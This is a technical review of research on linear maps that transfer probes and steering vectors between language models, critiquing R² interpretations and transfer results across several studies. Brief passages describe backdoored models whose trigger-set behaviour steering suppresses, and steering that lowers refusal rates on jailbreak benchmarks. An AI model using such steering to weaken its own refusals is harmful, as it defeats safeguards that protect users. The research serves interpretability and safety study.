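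A very negative R² doesn't show that the predictions point in the wrong direction. The map from Granite-8B to Qwen-1.5B had the lowest score, −8.17, and Armstrong and colleagues say it orients activations in a direction nearly opposite to the correct one. But a map that got the average right and exactly reversed every deviation from it would make errors twice the size of the true deviations. Its squared error would be four times the variance, so R² would be 1 − 4 = −3. To reach −8.17 in this way, the predictions would have to vary about twice as much as the real activations. Ridge regression usually makes predictions vary less than the real values, so a wrong offset is a more likely cause.

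If the domains were orthogonal, arithmetic problems would differ from each other only in directions in which trivia questions don't vary. A ridge map fitted on trivia would ignore those differences and make the same prediction for every arithmetic problem. Its offset-corrected R² would then be exactly 0, so orthogonality could produce a negative R² only in combination with a wrong offset.

Orthogonality would also make it easier to build one map for both domains. A matrix can act independently on perpendicular directions, so a single matrix could act like the trivia map on the trivia directions and like the arithmetic map on the arithmetic directions. It could use a further direction to account for the difference between the two averages. The domains conflict only if they share directions on which the map must act differently for each domain. Armstrong and colleagues describe the domains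 as both orthogonal and geometrically incompatible, but orthogonality would remove the main source of incompatibility.

Researchers could test orthogonality directly, without a cross-model map, by comparing the directions in which one model's activations vary on trivia with those in which they vary on arithmetic. The comparison needs a baseline, because small samples can look orthogonal by chance. A vector in one random 199-dimensional subspace of a 2,048-dimensional space keeps, on average, less than 10% of its squared length when projected onto another such subspace. Researchers would therefore need to check whether the trivia and arithmetic directions overlap less than the directions from two separate samples of trivia questions do.

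The best argument for the paper's interpretation is that all 20 pairs failed in both directions. The models came from several companies and ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, so the failure is clearly not specific to one pair. However, the 20 pairs are not independent tests. They share four target models and one random seed, and for a given target model the trivia-to-arithmetic score changes by at most 0.55 between source models. The experiment also uses only one dataset for each domain, so it can't separate the effect of arithmetic from other differences between GSM8K and TruthfulQA, such as the length and style of the questions.

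### The later explanation

In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong and colleagues repeated the test with 11 models and nine domains. Averaged over 110 ordered pairs of models, the R² of a map fitted on one domain was 0.48 on unseen questions from that domain and −1.94 on the other eight. R² was negative for 90% of the 72 combinations of a fitting domain with a different test domain.

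This makes the boundary between verbal and arithmetic reasoning look much less special. GSM8K is the fitting or test domain in only 16 of the 72 combinations. About 65 combinations had a negative R², so at least about 49 of the negative results did not involve GSM8K. If a negative R² were evidence of orthogonal subspaces, nearly every question set would need its own orthogonal subspace.

Armstrong and colleagues now describe the earlier failures as an inability to extrapolate beyond the fitting data. A single map fitted on all nine domains had an average R² of 0.47, about the same as the specialised maps. They also found little sign of curvature. A kernel map, which can represent nonlinear relations, raised R² by only 0.05, and linear maps fitted on local neighbourhoods predicted no better than one global map. These results suggest that the narrow maps failed mainly because their fitting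 data lacked information, rather than because each domain needs a different linear map.

These results contradict the earlier paper's practical claim that one map can't work for several kinds of reasoning. They don't show whether the domains are orthogonal, since a shared map would also work if they were orthogonal. The advice to fit a map on data that represents the domain where it will be used still holds.

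The orthogonality claim had already influenced *Dead Weights, Live Signals*, in which Armstrong and colleagues connected five language models with learned matrices. They gave the supposed orthogonality of domains as a reason to train these matrices on the task itself instead of fitting them beforehand. They also fitted a ridge map from Llama-3.2-1B to Qwen2.5-1.5B on 50 factual questions. The map had an R² of 0.30, compared with −0.24 after shuffling, but they did not test it on another domain. The same group at the University of Houston wrote all three papers, so neither of the later ones is an independent replication.

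### What happens to the model's answers

*Thinking in Different Spaces* raises the question of whether a map fitted on trivia can steer arithmetic, but reports only R², which doesn't measure how much damage the map would do if used to change a model's behaviour. Whenever Armstrong and colleagues changed a model's answers, they used a map fitted on the same domain. They therefore showed that maps predict activations poorly in a different domain, but didn't test whether the maps also fail to steer behaviour there.

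The correction rate is how often blending in the larger model's translated activation turned a wrong answer into a right one. Over the 20 pairs, it averaged 25.2% on TruthfulQA, with a range of 14.0% to 50.0%, and 25.5% on GSM8K, with a range of 8.5% to 43.3%.

Each of these figures is a pair's best result over 128 settings (16 combinations of layers at eight strengths each), which inflates the rates. For example, if a pair had 50 wrong answers to correct and every setting had a true correction rate of 15%, the best of 128 independent settings would reach about 28% by luck. The real settings are not independent, so the inflation is probably smaller. Selection also can't fully explain the rates, because at a strength of 0.25, Phi-3-Mini's correction rate on TruthfulQA averaged 26.5% over all source models and layers.

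A larger problem is that Armstrong and colleagues did not compare these rates with the effect of a random change of the same size. Any disturbance that changes a wrong answer has some chance of making it right. Their scoring rule may raise that chance, because it counts a response as correct if a reference answer appears anywhere in it. If they applied the rule unchanged to arithmetic, a response containing "18" would match a reference answer of "8", although they present the rule as conservative because it misses correct answers with different wording.

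Syed's *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) includes the kind of control missing here. Syed compares a steering vector passed through a ridge map with a random vector, an orthogonal vector and one from the wrong layer or source model, all of the same length. Syed counts an effect as specific to the mapped vector only if every control produces less than half of it. According to Armstrong and colleagues, Syed found that random and orthogonal vectors changed behaviour about as much as the mapped one.

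Armstrong and colleagues also found almost no correlation (−0.07) between a map's R² and its correction rate. They take this to mean that pointing in the right direction matters more than explaining most of the variance. This is plausible, but all the correction rates came from maps used in their own domain, so we can't infer from the correlation how a map with an R² of −3.8 would affect behaviour. Noise in the correction rates would also push the correlation towards zero.

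In the follow-up, Armstrong and colleagues took a direction that scores possible answers to a question by how correct they are, and carried it to other models through a map fitted only on GSM8K. On TruthfulQA, the carried direction gave 15% of the accuracy improvement that the target model's native direction gave. A sentiment probe carried through the same kind of map was right 57.5% of the time, compared with 89.5% for the native probe and 50% for chance.

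An offset error can't explain the TruthfulQA result, because it wouldn't change how the possible answers rank. The matrix must have lost most of the direction. Arithmetic may not be the only reason, because the test changed the prompt format as well as the subject. The GSM8K map was fitted on questions alone, while the direction scores a question followed by a proposed answer.

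## Maps fitted on general text and applied to specific tasks

The maps that failed on arithmetic were fitted on a few hundred questions of one kind. Sadeghi and Becker instead fitted maps on 12,800 pieces of Wikipedia text, chosen without regard to any concept, and used them to transfer probes and steering vectors for truthfulness and sentiment between models. The maps were much less accurate on the truthfulness and sentiment texts than on Wikipedia. The probes still kept most of their AUROC in the new model, but the steering vectors usually kept less of their effect.

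### Wikipedia maps on answers and reviews

Sadeghi and Becker used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, which make six ordered pairs of source and target. They recorded activations at the last token of each text, from a layer about 44% of the way through each model.

For truthfulness, the probes and steering vectors were built from 408 TruthfulQA questions, each paired with one reference answer at a time and labelled true or false. The probes were tested on 2,938 answers to the other 409 questions. For sentiment, the texts were the first 120 words of Yelp reviews, with 1,000 reviews for building the probes and steering vectors and 1,000 for testing. None of these texts were used to fit the maps. The TruthfulQA texts also had a new format, "Q: question A: answer".

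On unseen Wikipedia text, the maps had an R² of 0.48 to 0.70. This fell to 0.23 to 0.47 on the reviews and 0.13 to 0.26 on the TruthfulQA answers.

The table shows how much of the native tool's performance each transferred tool kept. Steering vectors use the forward map and probes use the reverse map, so it also gives the R² of both maps on the concept's texts.

| Concept | Source → target | Forward map R² | Steering effect kept | Reverse map R² | Above-chance AUROC kept |
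|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama → Qwen | 0.16 | 64% | 0.14 | 81% |
| Truthfulness | Llama → Gemma | 0.26 | 44% | 0.15 | 89% |
| Truthfulness | Qwen → Llama | 0.14 | 54% | 0.16 | 83% |
| Truthfulness | Qwen → Gemma | 0.25 | 53% | 0.13 | 88% |
| Truthfulness | Gemma → Llama | 0.15 | 62% | 0.26 | 91% |
| Truthfulness | Gemma → Qwen | 0.13 | 69% | 0.25 | 89% |
| Sentiment | Llama → Qwen | 0.33 | 93% | 0.24 | 89% |
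| Sentiment | Llama → Gemma | 0.47 | 72% | 0.23 | 86% |
| Sentiment | Qwen → Llama | 0.24 | 65% | 0.33 | 91% |
| Sentiment | Qwen → Gemma | 0.37 | 70% | 0.28 | 91% |
| Sentiment | Gemma → Llama | 0.23 | 70% | 0.47 | 91% |
| Sentiment | Gemma → Qwen | 0.28 | 81% | 0.37 | 91% |

None of these R² values is negative, whereas the R² of Armstrong and colleagues' trivia maps dropped from 0.34 to −3.83 on arithmetic. More varied fitting texts probably helped. But Sadeghi and Becker also used 64 times as many texts, and the two studies used different models, penalties and scaling, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from variety.

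### Why a probe survives a poor fit

The reverse map for Qwen's truthfulness probe in Gemma explained only 13% of the variance, but the probe kept 88% of the native above-chance AUROC.

Some of the low R² may come from the offset, which AUROC ignores. The map from Llama to Qwen had an R² of 0.56 on Wikipedia and 0.16 on TruthfulQA. If its matrix explained the differences between TruthfulQA answers as well as it explained those between Wikipedia sentences, an average error whose square is 40% of the target variance would account for the whole drop. The question-and-answer template could easily cause such an error, since it adds something to every TruthfulQA activation that the Wikipedia activations lack. It might also explain why R² fell further on TruthfulQA than on the reviews, which are ordinary prose. Sadeghi and Becker don't report an offset-corrected R², so this explanation is a guess.

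A probe can also separate true from false statements well despite large errors in its scores. Qwen's native truthfulness probe has an AUROC of 0.96, which corresponds to a gap of about 2.5 standard deviations between the classes. A transferred probe that gave the same scores plus random error unrelated to truth would still have an AUROC of 0.87 if the error's variance were 1.4 times that of the native scores within a class.

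Finally, the map only has to preserve the features the probe relies on, which it can do if those features vary across the fitting texts. Wikipedia sentences vary in tone, so a sentiment probe could plausibly still work on mapped activations. It is more surprising that a truthfulness probe works, because most Wikipedia sentences are true. But the source probe may partly rely on features that happen to separate true from false answers in TruthfulQA, such as cautious wording, and these do vary on Wikipedia. Sadeghi and Becker built and tested their truthfulness probes on the same dataset, and they point out that such probes can generalise poorly to other truthfulness data. Their result shows that the map preserves what separates the answers in TruthfulQA, which may not be truth in general.

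### What a high AUROC hides

The retained AUROC makes the probes look better than they are, because the native probes are so close to the ceiling. The transferred probes kept only 65 to 79% of the native d', which Sadeghi and Becker computed as

d' = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on a standard normal curve.

Llama's truthfulness probe had the weakest result when transferred to Qwen. It kept 81% of the native probe's above-chance AUROC, so its AUROC was about 0.87, compared with 0.96 for the native probe. Its d' was about 1.6, compared with 2.5. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both classes, and each probe's threshold gives false alarms on 1% of negative examples, the native probe would catch about 57% of the positives and the transferred one about 24%, less than half as many.

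The loss was smaller for a third concept, whether a model can answer a question. Sadeghi and Becker had each model answer 4,000 questions from the trivia dataset PopQA, six times per question, and labelled a question "unknown" if none of the six answers was correct. The transferred probes kept 89 to 96% of the native probes' above-chance AUROC and 82 to 92% of their d'.

The models differ in what they know, and the labels of any two models agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.56 to 0.65 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). But the models declined to answer most of the questions in the "unknown" class, so the probes may largely detect features that make any model likely to decline, such as an obscure subject.

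### Steering at equal side effect

It is harder to compare steering vectors fairly. A vector that disturbs a model more can change its answers more, even if the vector has less to do with the concept. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared vectors at the same side effect on unrelated text. They defined the side effect as

K = average over neutral sentences of KL(p₀ ‖ p_T)

where p₀ and p_T are the model's probabilities for the next token without and with steering, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. They averaged it over 200 Wikipedia sentences that they had kept out of the maps.

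They first steered each target model with its native mean difference, at a strength of 10% of the activation's length (1% in Gemma), and recorded K. They then tried six strengths of the transferred vector and interpolated to find its effect at the same K. For truthfulness, they measured the effect as the change in the log-likelihood of the true answer minus that of the most likely false answer. For sentiment, they used the change in the odds of eight positive words relative to eight negative ones after the phrase "Overall, the experience was".

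The transferred mean differences had 44 to 69% of the native effect for truthfulness and 65 to 93% for sentiment. For "unknown", they produced 30 to 79% of the native increase in abstention on questions the model had answered wrongly and inconsistently.

Sadeghi and Becker caution that part of this loss may come from the maps rather than from a real difference in how the models respond to a concept. They fitted the maps on Wikipedia alone, and a better map might recover some of the effect. R² is little help in judging this, because the forward maps into Gemma had the highest R² on TruthfulQA, yet the truthfulness vectors carried into Gemma kept the least of their effect.

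The side-effect measurement might also contribute. The maps' output stays within the directions in which the target varied on Wikipedia, so transferred vectors might disturb predictions on Wikipedia sentences more than a native vector does. They would then reach the side-effect limit at a lower strength and appear weaker. Measuring K on other kinds of text would test this.

How well a transfer appears to work also depends on which native direction it is compared with. For sentiment, Sadeghi and Becker also transferred a direction partway between the mean difference and the corrected probe. It had 79 to 120% of the effect of the target's native mean difference, but 63 to 85% of the effect of a native direction of the same intermediate kind, which steers sentiment better than the mean difference does.

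A transferred vector can work even when its cosine similarity with the native vector is low. The sentiment vectors carried from Llama and Qwen into Gemma had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's native mean difference, so the first pointed slightly away from it and the second was nearly at right angles to it. They still had 72% and 70% of its effect. Sadeghi and Becker's explanation is that most of the length of Gemma's mean difference lies in directions that don't carry the concept, and the transferred vectors agree with it only in the part that does.

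### The wrong rule and a pure rotation

As a check, Sadeghi and Becker also transferred probes with the rule for steering vectors, and vice versa. The table gives the share of native performance that remained, over both concepts.

| Tool | How it was transferred | Into Llama or Qwen | Into Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Reverse map, transposed (correct) | 81 to 91% | 86 to 91% |
| Probe | Forward map (wrong) | 62 to 87% | −10 to 17% |
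| Probe | Procrustes rotation | 80 to 95% | 57 to 90% |
| Steering vector | Forward map (correct) | 54 to 93% | 44 to 72% |
| Steering vector | Reverse map, transposed (wrong) | −13 to 85% | 21 to 32% |

Probes transferred to Gemma with the wrong rule lost almost all of their above-chance AUROC, although the researchers had fitted all the maps on the same neutral text. An experimenter who made this mistake could easily blame the fitting data. The mistake would be easy to miss between Llama and Qwen, where probes transferred with the wrong rule still kept 62 to 86% of their above-chance AUROC.

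The failures involving Gemma probably come from large directions in its activations that don't carry the concept. Gemma's mean difference is a poor probe, with an AUROC of 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, and vectors mapped forward into Gemma have the same weakness. When Gemma's mean difference was mapped into Llama and Qwen, it produced −13% to 7% of the native steering effect under the wrong rule and 62% to 81% under the correct one.

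The rotation transferred probes as well as or better than the ridge map in nine of the twelve cases, and was clearly worse only for sentiment probes transferred to Gemma. Armstrong and colleagues' rotations had negative R², and this result is another sign that such a score is a poor predictor of how well a rotation transfers probes, although the two studies used different models and texts. Sadeghi and Becker did not use the rotation for steering.

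### How firm the comparison is

Transferred probes did better than transferred steering vectors in 11 of the 12 cases, but only one case showed a clear difference under the criteria Sadeghi and Becker set before running the experiment. They called a probe or steering vector strongly shared if it kept at least 80% of its native performance and weakly shared if it kept less than 50%. In that one case, where truthfulness tools were transferred from Llama to Gemma, the probe was strongly shared and the steering vector was weakly shared. In two sentiment cases, both were strongly shared. The other nine cases were inconclusive, mostly because the steering vector kept between 50% and 80%.

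They had also planned a category for cases where neither tool transferred well, but it required the map's R² on the concept texts to be at least 80% of its R² on neutral text. The best map reached 67%, so no result could qualify. The rule is sensible because it stops researchers from attributing a failure to the models when it may come from the map.

The comparison also treats a ratio of AUROCs and a ratio of steering effects as if they measured the same thing. With d' in place of AUROC, the probes did better in nine of the twelve cases instead of eleven. All twelve cases use the same three models, so a peculiarity of Gemma affects eight of them.

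### General text or the task's own texts

Sadeghi and Becker never fitted a map on the concept texts, so their results don't show whether doing so would have helped. A newcomer to interpretability, working alone, compared general and task-specific maps between models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and posted the project on a forum. The general map was fitted on 10,000 texts from the Pile, a broad collection of web pages, books and code, and the task map on the texts used to train the source probe. The table gives the accuracy of the transferred probes, where chance is 50%.

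| Models | Task | General map | Task map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B and 3B | Sentiment | 66.7% | 81.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B and 3B | Toxicity | 73.9% | 77.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B | Topic (sports or not) | 71.3% | 50.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B | Toxicity | 63.6% | 58.9% |

The two maps performed about equally on topic within the Llama family, where the general map reached 97%, and on sentiment between Gemma and Qwen, where both were near chance.

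Overfitting could explain why the task map did better than the general map within a model family but worse between families. A matrix from Gemma's 2,304 dimensions to Qwen's 1,536 has 3.5 million entries. The 10,000 general texts provide about 15 million equations, but a task set of 1,000 texts would provide only 1.5 million. The two Llama models have similar activations, so even a small sample might give a usable map. Gemma's and Qwen's activations are much less similar, so a map fitted on a small sample would fit more noise.

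But overfitting doesn't easily explain the topic result. Telling sports news from other news should be the easiest of these tasks, and the task map was fitted on the same kind of text. An accuracy of 50.2% is complete failure, which may point to a fault in the fitting procedure.

The task map's advantage on sentiment is hard to interpret too. Accuracy depends on the threshold, and a general map is likely to have the wrong offset for film reviews, while a map fitted on film reviews has the right one. The task map could therefore be 14 points more accurate even if its matrix were no better. Comparing AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, would show whether the matrix is better. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because the write-up elsewhere reports about 75% for sentiment transfer within the Llama family with a map limited to rank 256.

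These results don't show which kind of text is better. General text covers more directions, while the task's own texts vary more along the directions the probe needs and give the right offset. Fitting on both together would be the obvious next experiment. Armstrong and colleagues' pooled map did about as well over nine domains as the specialised ones, which suggests that mixing texts does little harm to the fit, although they measured this by R².

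### Image models

*Nature vs. Nurture* (ICLR 2026) used linear encoders and decoders to translate between every pair of image models in a varied set. It found limits to compatibility across models and domains, and translation quality varied with the models' architecture and training. Training also mattered in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), where two models' similarity on one dataset better predicted their similarity on another if they had learned from images without labels or captions.

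Radwan (2026) reports more optimistic results in *The Shared Substrate of Modern Encoders*. He combined the activations of five image models and, for each kind of image, found the 16 directions in which they varied most. He compared these sets of directions using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score from 0 to 1. The median score was 0.68 across photographs, medical scans, satellite images and microscopy, and 0.60 after he added four more kinds, including sketches and galaxy images. Random sets of 16 directions scored 0.19.

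If language models behaved the same way, fewer of the directions that matter would be missing from narrow fitting data. But the 16 directions come from a combined space of 5,888 dimensions, and a probe may depend on any of the others. CKA also subtracts the average activation before comparing, so it can't detect an offset error. *Dogs aren't Cars* shows that CKA mixes agreement about categories with agreement about individual images, and that agreement about categories dominates when the images span many of them. Radwan found almost no relation between how well a model matched the shared directions and how well its features worked on new tasks (a rank correlation of −0.08). Some of his results also differ between versions of the paper. With four directions instead of 16, for example, the median similarity was 0.31 in one and 0.55 in the other.

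Shared geometry doesn't help much if the fitting data leave out the concept itself. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) reports on adapters trained to pass an image model's activations to a language model, with certain concepts left out of the training data. With a linear adapter, the language model detected those concepts in only 1.2% of cases, compared with 84 to 86% for adapters trained on all the data. Two more powerful, nonlinear adapters reached only 2.0% and 2.2%, so linearity was not the main problem.

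## Held-out concepts and behaviours

Several groups report that one linear map can transfer many concepts between two models, including concepts absent from its fitting data. These results can be consistent with the failures on arithmetic, because most of them involve new concepts in familiar kinds of text. In some experiments even the concept was familiar, because the researchers fitted the map on the same texts that define the steering vector.

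### Maps fitted on the concept's own texts

*Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest claim, that different concepts share one linear transformation. It used the chat versions of Llama2-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama3.1-8B and eleven concepts. Seven concepts, including refusal, sycophancy and corrigibility (a willingness to accept correction), come from multiple-choice questions, each with one answer that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. The other four are harmfulness, fairness, happiness and fear.

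In the first experiment, each map was fitted on the texts that define a concept, then used to transfer that concept's steering vector from the source model to the target. The transferred vectors worked as well as the target model's own. For the seven multiple-choice concepts, the probability that the steered model gave to the answer showing the behaviour was within 2.1 percentage points of the result with the target's own vector, in all 42 combinations of concept, source and target.

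Simple algebra predicts this agreement, whatever the models have in common. Each concept has at most 1,000 pairs of texts, or 2,000 texts, while an activation has 3,584 dimensions in Qwen2-7B and 4,096 in the two Llama models. With fewer texts than dimensions, unpenalised least squares can fit every text exactly, so M a_i = b_i, where a_i and b_i are the source and target activations on text i. A mean difference is a weighted sum of activations, with positive weights c_i for texts that show the concept and negative weights for the others. The map therefore turns the source steering vector into

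M (Σ c_i a_i) = Σ c_i (M a_i) = Σ c_i b_i

which is the target model's native steering vector. The remaining small differences may come from numerical error. The experiment shows that the computation works, but it would have given the same result for two models with unrelated concepts.

For harmfulness, fairness, happiness and fear, Huang and colleagues' steering vector is the direction in which activation differences between paired texts vary most. This is also a weighted sum of activations, but the weights come from the source model, so the map applies the source's weights to the target's own activations for those texts. A harmfulness vector from Qwen2-0.5B produced harmful responses from Qwen2-7B in 86 to 88% of tests, although the small model's own rate never exceeded 54%. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that small models can steer larger ones, but they fitted the map on the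 larger model's activations for the same harmful and harmless texts, and those activations contain most of what is needed to steer it.

In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) report that steering vectors carried from one model to another could suppress unwanted behaviour set off by a trigger in the prompt. The models had been fine-tuned on the same backdoor data. According to Bello and colleagues, Oozeer's team fitted its maps on the data that defined the steering vectors, relied mainly on a nonlinear autoencoder, and had mixed or negative results with affine maps. The team's success is therefore weak evidence of how a linear map handles a behaviour outside its fitting data.

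### Maps fitted on a different concept

The second experiment by Huang and colleagues is a better test because they fitted the map on one concept's texts and used it to transfer another concept's steering vector. The table compares the results of both experiments, averaged over the three target models and, for transferred vectors, over both possible sources.

| Concept and measure | No steering | Native vector | Map from the same concept | Map from another concept |
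|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven multiple-choice concepts: probability of the matching answer | 56.9% | 68.5% | 68.5% | 66.9% |
| Harmfulness: share of harmful responses | 1.3% | 94.7% | 94.0% | 51.0% |
| Fairness: share of responses with gendered terms (lower is better) | 78.0% | 47.3% | 50.7% | 42.3% |
| Happiness: score out of 10 | 5.0 | 8.1 | 8.4 | 6.3 |
| Fear: score out of 10 | 4.6 | 7.6 | 8.4 | 5.0 |

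On the multiple-choice concepts, maps fitted on another concept kept 86% of the native effect, which is evidence of transfer. When Huang and colleagues replaced the map with a random matrix, the probabilities moved to around 50%, as if the model were guessing. Maps from other concepts sometimes did much better. For example, they raised the probability of the matching answer for AI coordination in Llama2 from 30% to about 80%.

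However, the seven concepts share a format. Every text is a multiple-choice question followed by an answer, so a map fitted on sycophancy has been fitted on the same kind of text that defines refusal. Harmfulness, happiness and fear come from differently worded prompts, and maps fitted on other concepts lost much more of the effect on these three. The paper doesn't list which concept's map was used for which other concept, so we can't tell whether the worst losses occurred when the format changed as well as the concept.

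The fairness result looks better than that of native steering, but the measure is crude. Huang and colleagues prompted the model 50 times to describe a patient and counted how often the words "women" and "female" appeared. A vector that disrupts the text could lower this count without making the model fairer.

They also set the steering strength for harmfulness, fairness, happiness and fear by hand. For fear, they used a strength of 0.5 in four of the six pairs when the map was fitted on another concept, and 1.5 to 6 in the same pairs when it was fitted on fear itself. Different maps can stretch a vector by different amounts, so these strengths aren't directly comparable. The small effect on fear might therefore be due to a poor direction or just to steering that was too weak.

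Free-form answers to questions about the seven multiple-choice concepts gave weaker results. GPT-4o mini scored how strongly each answer showed the behaviour. With maps fitted on other concepts, 16 of the 42 average scores were lower than without steering. Across all eleven concepts and both kinds of scoring, Huang and colleagues count 17 failures in 216 cases, but their table has 108 results, 22 of them worse than no steering.

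They explain the generalisation by comparing the matrices. Maps fitted on different multiple-choice concepts had a structural similarity of 0.87 to 0.95, on a measure designed for comparing images, while random matrices scored at most 0.13. Part of this similarity may come from the average activations rather than the concepts. The maps have no offset, so each matrix also has to map the average source activation to the average target activation. Texts with the same template probably have similar averages, which would give all seven matrices a large common part. Subtracting the averages before fitting would show how similar the matrices are without that part.

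### One map fitted on general text

Bello and colleagues mapped layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B to layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and used the map to transfer steering vectors for refusal and for 13 behaviours defined by multiple-choice questions, such as narcissism and a preference for short-term reward. They fitted the map on ten million tokens of the Pile, with a third replaced by chat logs for chat models, and used none of the texts that define the steering vectors. The fitting data left out both the concepts and the question format by design, although such a broad collection may well contain similar text.

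For each question, the difference between the model's scores for the two answers was computed under the transferred vector and under the native one. The average correlation between these two sets of differences ranged from 0.73 for short-term reward to 0.98 for the belief that no humans are watching.

These correlations overstate the evidence for transfer. An unsteered model already favours one answer much more on some questions than on others, and those differences remain after mild steering. Even two vectors that had no effect would produce a correlation of 1. A better comparison would subtract the unsteered scores and correlate the changes.

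The refusal test measures behaviour more directly. Bello and colleagues built the steering vector from 128 harmless and 128 harmful requests and generated 15 responses at each of a range of strengths. They report that transferred and native vectors had the same effect, but 15 responses per strength are too few to detect a modest difference.

#### Adding the offset to a steering vector

Bello and colleagues write the transferred steering vector as

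A v + p

where A is the map's matrix, v the source vector and p the offset. But a steering vector is a difference between activations, so the offset should cancel, leaving A v. The extra term p is the map's prediction for an activation of zero, which is unlikely to resemble any activation the model produces on real text.

Every transferred vector then contains the same constant, p. If p were three times as long as A v and perpendicular to it, the cosine similarity between the transferred vector and A v would be only 0.32. Two concepts with perpendicular A v would have transferred vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.9, so steering towards either would have much the same effect.

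The offset also makes the result depend on which side of the concept the experimenter calls positive. Swapping the positive and negative texts should reverse a steering vector, but here it turns A v + p into −A v + p instead of −A v − p. This makes little difference if p is short compared with A v, but Bello and colleagues don't report the length of p, so it is unclear how much it affected their results.

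### Transfer through shared reference texts

Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, fit no regression between models. They run 300 reference prompts, called anchors, through each model and describe an activation by its cosine similarity to each of the 300 anchor activations. These lists of 300 numbers are comparable across models, even when the activations have different widths. To carry a direction v_A from one model to another, they convert it to such a list and then use the list to weight the target model's anchor activations:

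v_B = Âᵦᵀ Âₐ v_A

Each row of Âₐ and Âᵦ is one anchor's activation in the source and target model, respectively, after subtracting the average and scaling to length 1. Kim and Han subtract the average from activations but not from directions, which avoids the offset problem.

This is still a cross-model map. Up to scale, it is the map that ridge regression on the scaled anchor activations gives when the penalty λ is very large, because (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ is then close to I/λ. The method therefore never divides by a small variance, which protects it from noise, but it favours directions in which the anchors vary a lot.

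#### Detecting concepts in a new model

Kim and Han tested ten concepts, including refusal, sentiment and mathematics, in Llama-3.1, Qwen-2.5, Mistral-7B, Phi-4 and Gemma-2. They held out one model at a time, trained probes on the similarity lists from the other four, and applied the probes to the held-out model. With Llama, Qwen, Mistral or Phi held out, the mean AUROC was 0.95, and a classifier chose the right concept out of ten 83% of the time. With Gemma held out, the mean AUROC was 0.74, and the classifier was right 16% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing.

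The ten-way accuracy partly measures how well the classifier recognises datasets. Each concept's examples come from a particular benchmark, so the classifier can often identify the concept from their style or format. Gender bias and race bias came from the same benchmark, and in Qwen, Mistral and Phi the classifier assigned nearly all the examples of both to a single concept.

The AUROC has a similar weakness for mathematics, science, factual questions and toxicity, where the positive and negative examples come from different datasets. It is more informative for the six concepts where both come from the same dataset. In the four models other than Gemma, the average AUROC for these concepts ranged from 0.77 for emotion to 1.00 for sycophancy. Kim and Han don't report results for native probes, so we can't say how much the transfer reduced detection performance.

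The anchors also include some of the same kinds of text as the tests. They come from 15 benchmarks, including the sources of the mathematics, factual and toxicity examples, although no prompt appears in both. The refusal probe provides a partial test on new text. Kim and Han trained it on one set of requests and tested it on two others. Its AUROC was 0.96 on XSTest, which supplied 20 of the anchors, and 0.81 on JailbreakBench, which supplied none. The lack of anchors from JailbreakBench may not explain the lower score, because Kim and Han attribute part of it to borderline requests among that benchmark's harmless examples.

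This level of detection required few anchors. With Mistral as the target, 75 anchors gave an AUROC of 0.952 and 600 gave 0.959. The smaller set still included five prompts from each of the 15 benchmarks, so the result is consistent with variety mattering more than the number of anchors.

#### Steering a new model

For steering, Kim and Han averaged the directions from the other four models and transferred the average to Mistral. The table shows how much each measure changed between steering strengths of −5 and +5.

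| Behaviour and test prompts | Transferred vector | Native vector | Random vector | Share of native effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, WildJailbreak | +0.22 | +0.31 | +0.03 | 71% |
| Refusal, JailbreakBench | +0.43 | +0.44 | +0.07 | 98% |
| Refusal, XSTest | +0.46 | +0.55 | +0.02 | 84% |
| Sentiment | +0.23 | +0.50 | +0.07 | 46% |
| Emotion (anger minus joy) | +0.53 | +1.17 | −0.12 | 45% |

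The refusal direction came from WildJailbreak, so the other two refusal tests show that it works on new sets of requests. They are a weaker test of how well the map generalises, because 80 of the 300 anchors come from safety benchmarks.

The change of 0.46 on XSTest is also the difference between steering in opposite directions. Steering towards refusal raised the measured refusal rate from 0.86 to 1.00, and steering away lowered it from 0.86 to 0.54. Kim and Han count any response that a safety classifier labels safe as a refusal, so these rates include harmless answers.

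Transferred steering had no consistent effect on bias or mathematical accuracy, but neither did native steering. These cases therefore say nothing about the map.

#### The exception of Gemma

Kim and Han also compared the concept directions by the cosine similarity of their lists. The average was 0.79 between Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, but only 0.19 between Gemma and the others, with slightly negative values for science and factual questions. They chose each model's layer to maximise this kind of agreement, which required labelled texts from every model, including the held-out one. This probably didn't inflate the detection results much, because the layer five-eighths of the way through every model gave scores at least as good.

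The weaker results for Gemma may come from the method as much as from Gemma's concepts. Sadeghi and Becker traced their difficulties with a later Gemma model to large directions that don't carry the concept. Kim and Han's method gives such directions a lot of weight, and the mean differences it starts from can also contain them. One could test this explanation with a method that gives high-variance directions less weight.

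### Maps fitted on word vectors

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, held out words instead of behaviours. For each word, they computed the direction at a given layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce it. They start from the word's output vector u, which the model multiplies by its final activation to score the word, and trace it back to the earlier layer:

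v = Jᵀ u

The matrix J describes how a small change at the earlier layer affects the final one, averaged over 256 short passages from Wikipedia.

They fitted a rotation on the vectors of 6,000 words and used it to map the vectors of 300 others, for 56 ordered pairs of language models from different families. No test word shared a stem with a fitting word, so fitting on "elephants" could not help with "elephant". A fitting word with a similar meaning could still help, because they removed words with related meanings only in their tests on image classifiers.

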